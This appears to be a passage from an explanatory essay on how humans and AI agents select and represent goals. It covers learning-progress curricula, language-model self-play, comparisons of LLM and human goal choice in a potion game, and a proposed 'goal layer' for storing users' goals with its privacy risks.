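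The researchers compared models of how players chose potions. The model that combined past performance with latent progress explained the choices best, with an average weight across participants of 0.63 out of 1. A version that also included relationships between the recipes had a weight of 0.22, and a model with performance and ordinary learning progress had 0.12. Players mostly chose potions they had rarely made but were close to solving.

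Players may also seem to prefer potions with low LLP because they tend to stick with one potion, and every new attempt lowers that potion's LLP. Molinaro and colleagues checked this by adding a tendency to repeat choices, which improved the fit but didn't change which model performed best. The study still covers only a menu of six goals with a known number of possible solutions, and the formula has no obvious equivalent for a goal like learning to cook. In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv propose generating goals as programs to narrow down a larger set of options, but their abstract reports no results.

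Artificial agents have mostly used ordinary learning progress to choose goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) tested whether this helps an agent learn more. The agent was a small language model in a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants with water, and feed plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water, and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. An agent that chose goals at random would therefore spend about 400,000 of its 500,000 attempts on impossible goals and about 500 on carnivores.

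The agent usually chose goals in proportion to

$$\text{ALP}(g) = |\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\,|$$

where C is its estimated chance of success. A goal that has gone from 20% to 50% scores 0.3, and so does one that has gone from 50% to 20%, since the agent may need to practise a skill it is losing. With so many goals, the agent can't try each one often enough to measure C directly. MAGELLAN has a copy of the language model predict it, so that progress on one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals.

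With this method, the agent reached at least 90% success on all four types of possible goal. Neither random choice nor learning progress measured separately for each goal achieved this. So choosing by learning progress helped, but only when the agent could generalise between goals. An agent that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster still, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world. Their agent also chose from goals it was given and did not invent any.

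The choice of goal seems to matter more in some environments than in others. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) compared agents that practised only goals they had already seen achieved with agents that picked from all goals at random. The difference was small in the game Craftax-Classic, but in Craftax, random choice made every method significantly worse. With the paper's own method, agents learn about all goals from every step, so they gained something even from attempts at impossible goals.

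Learning progress also doesn't measure whether a skill is useful. A robot could keep improving at balancing cups and never learn to deliver one. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) treats learning progress as the conventional baseline, and adds estimates of a task's feasibility and its potential to help with later tasks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) chooses goals by difficulty and leaves a version with learning progress to future work.

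### When a language model sets its own exercises

Larger language models now use a related signal. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves tasks, and it is rewarded for proposing tasks that it should learn from solving. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that such rewards are highest for tasks that the model solves some of the time. Rewarding intermediate success is slightly different from rewarding learning progress. A model that guesses coin tosses will always be right about half the time, so a reward for intermediate success would favour that task even though there is nothing to learn.

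Self-made tasks can also go wrong in ways that better rewards don't fix. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a model wrote short programs and predicted their output. When the researchers removed the filter that decided which tasks could enter training, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward they tried. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that without outside correction, a model tends to propose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) supplies some correction in its coding experiments by rewarding tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a fixed set of outside problems would. The model is then less autotelic than it appears, because people have chosen part of the direction.

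Language models don't necessarily choose goals the way people do, either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* gave the potion game to five models and compared them with the same 175 students. People made the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns and scored 64% on a surprise test of all six. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, largely by repeating potions they had already solved, but did much worse on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly perfectly on it. Telling models to act like the human participants made little difference.

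The models were from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Eight of the students also kept making a few familiar potions and did worse on the test, so the pattern isn't unique to machines. But the students varied widely, while separate runs of the same model were much alike. An organisation that had one model choose goals for thousands of people could lose that variety.

### A stored record of people's goals

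Unlike an autotelic agent, an assistant at work usually has plenty of other people's goals to serve but sees only their latest request. In November 2026, Molinaro and colleagues proposed storing users' goals in a lasting "goal layer" that both people and AI systems could consult. Nobody has yet built and tested this system. Molinaro and colleagues all work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools for office work.

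The goal layer's design is based on three claims from psychology about human goals. People are often unaware of some of their goals or haven't put them into words, so the layer should state goals explicitly. Goals change as people learn more, so the layer must allow revision. Goals also form hierarchies, in which small tasks serve larger aims, so the layer should store the links between them.

The result is a graph in which each goal has entries for what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to a broader one, and "how" links it to the steps that would achieve it. For example, "bring coffee to the office" might have the link "why: make the visitor feel welcome". If the coffee machine is broken, the robot can work out that tea would probably do, which it couldn't tell from the original sentence alone. If the link were "why: test the new coffee machine", tea would be useless.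 One task can serve several goals, and a step towards one goal can get in the way of another. The graph also records whether a goal is active, finished or abandoned, how it has changed, and whether a person stated it or a system inferred it.

Research supports parts of this plan. The proposal cites a review of experiments in which monitoring progress helped people reach their goals. It also cites a 2026 study in which people were more likely to act on goals they wrote themselves than on goals written by AI, even though the AI's goals were better formulated and just as relevant. For this reason, Molinaro and colleagues want systems to suggest goals and people to edit and approve them. This research doesn't show that the full graph would improve an assistant's work, or that busy people would keep it up to date.

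Inferring people's goals is difficult because a system works from past documents, messages and meetings, whereas goals concern the future. An assistant could explain everything a person did last month and still fail to predict what they want next. Researchers can't easily measure the assistant's errors, since they rarely have a reliable record of people's true goals, and people's own reports may be incomplete. Even an accurate record of a goal can soon be out of date, but asking users to confirm every change would be a burden.

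Privacy is another problem because the layer would combine information that is now scattered. For instance, an employee's searches, calendar and messages might together reveal a plan to change jobs. Molinaro and colleagues say that not every manager, colleague or AI system should see every goal, and that a goal inferred from behaviour shouldn't have the same standing as one its owner has endorsed. They also worry that employers could use the layer to decide what workers should pursue and then monitor them. They call for limits on access and use but don't say who would set and enforce them when the employer owns the system.

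### Should machines copy people at all?

An engineer can reasonably object that a machine needs whatever works, and that human goals are a poor model because a designer who copied them faithfully would copy their faults too. People leave out objectives that they later recognise as important. They want things that conflict, such as a quiet office and an open door. They sometimes keep a goal too long, like the players who walked extra steps to a target they had already chosen. In the potion game, 39 of the 175 students switched goals often and frequently failed to learn or remember the recipes.

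Some features of human goals may also exist only because of limits that machines don't share. A complicated rule for recognising success slows people's learning but doesn't necessarily slow a computer's. Persistence may similarly save people the effort of switching goals, which could be negligible for a robot.

*Causality in the human niche* makes the opposing case. It is about how people understand cause and effect, but its argument extends to goals. People's ways of thinking suit their environment, their limits and the goals they pursue, so machines that work in similar conditions should benefit from similar ones. People also designed much of that environment for themselves. A kitchen's labels, cupboards and recipes, for example, make sense to someone who thinks in terms of "make dinner" and "lay the table". The argument is a good reason to start from human goals when building a household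 robot, but a weak one for a program that schedules deliveries between warehouses.

The range of human goals is another argument in their favour. Davidson and colleagues point out that earlier work on goal inference mostly used simple goals, such as reaching one or more locations. The goals of players in the physics game combined bonuses, penalties and conditions on the ball's route. A system that works only on the tasks researchers invent may fail on goals like these. This is a reason to test machines on human goals, but it doesn't require a machine to store or choose its goals as people do.

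I think the strongest reason to keep some features of human goals is that people have to tell machines what they want and check that the machines have understood.

 It applies to the form in which people and machines exchange goals, and much less to the form that a controller uses internally.

For communication, a goal needs parts that people can read, combine and correct. A user who reads "coffee in the office, plants intact" can see that the plants are included and add a deadline. Links to broader goals help a machine interpret a vague request, and a record of who stated each goal helps people challenge a wrong guess. Goal inference also helps communication by filling in what people leave unsaid. These features are of little use to a warehouse program with a complete specification.

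For control, a machine has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, and it can often do this with a code that people can't interpret. In Sakib and colleagues' large ant maze, a list of random numbers for each goal worked about as well as exact distances. Choosing goals by learning progress also serves control, because it can speed up training whether or not people can read the goals. Its resemblance to human curiosity is at most an added benefit.

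Some features of human goals make a machine both easier for people to work with and better at its tasks. A machine must be able to revise its goals because users change their minds and because circumstances change, such as when a coffee machine breaks. Breaking a goal into parts helps people read it, and it helped Li and colleagues' robot arm learn tasks that nobody had recorded.

A designer who uses a readable goal for communication and a different representation for control has to check that the two agree. The stored goal may include "spare the plants" while the policy steers the robot over them. Reading the stored goal can't reveal this mismatch, so somebody has to put a plant in the robot's way and see what it does. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that representing a goal is different from acting on it, and describe their layer as infrastructure for alignment, not a solution to it.
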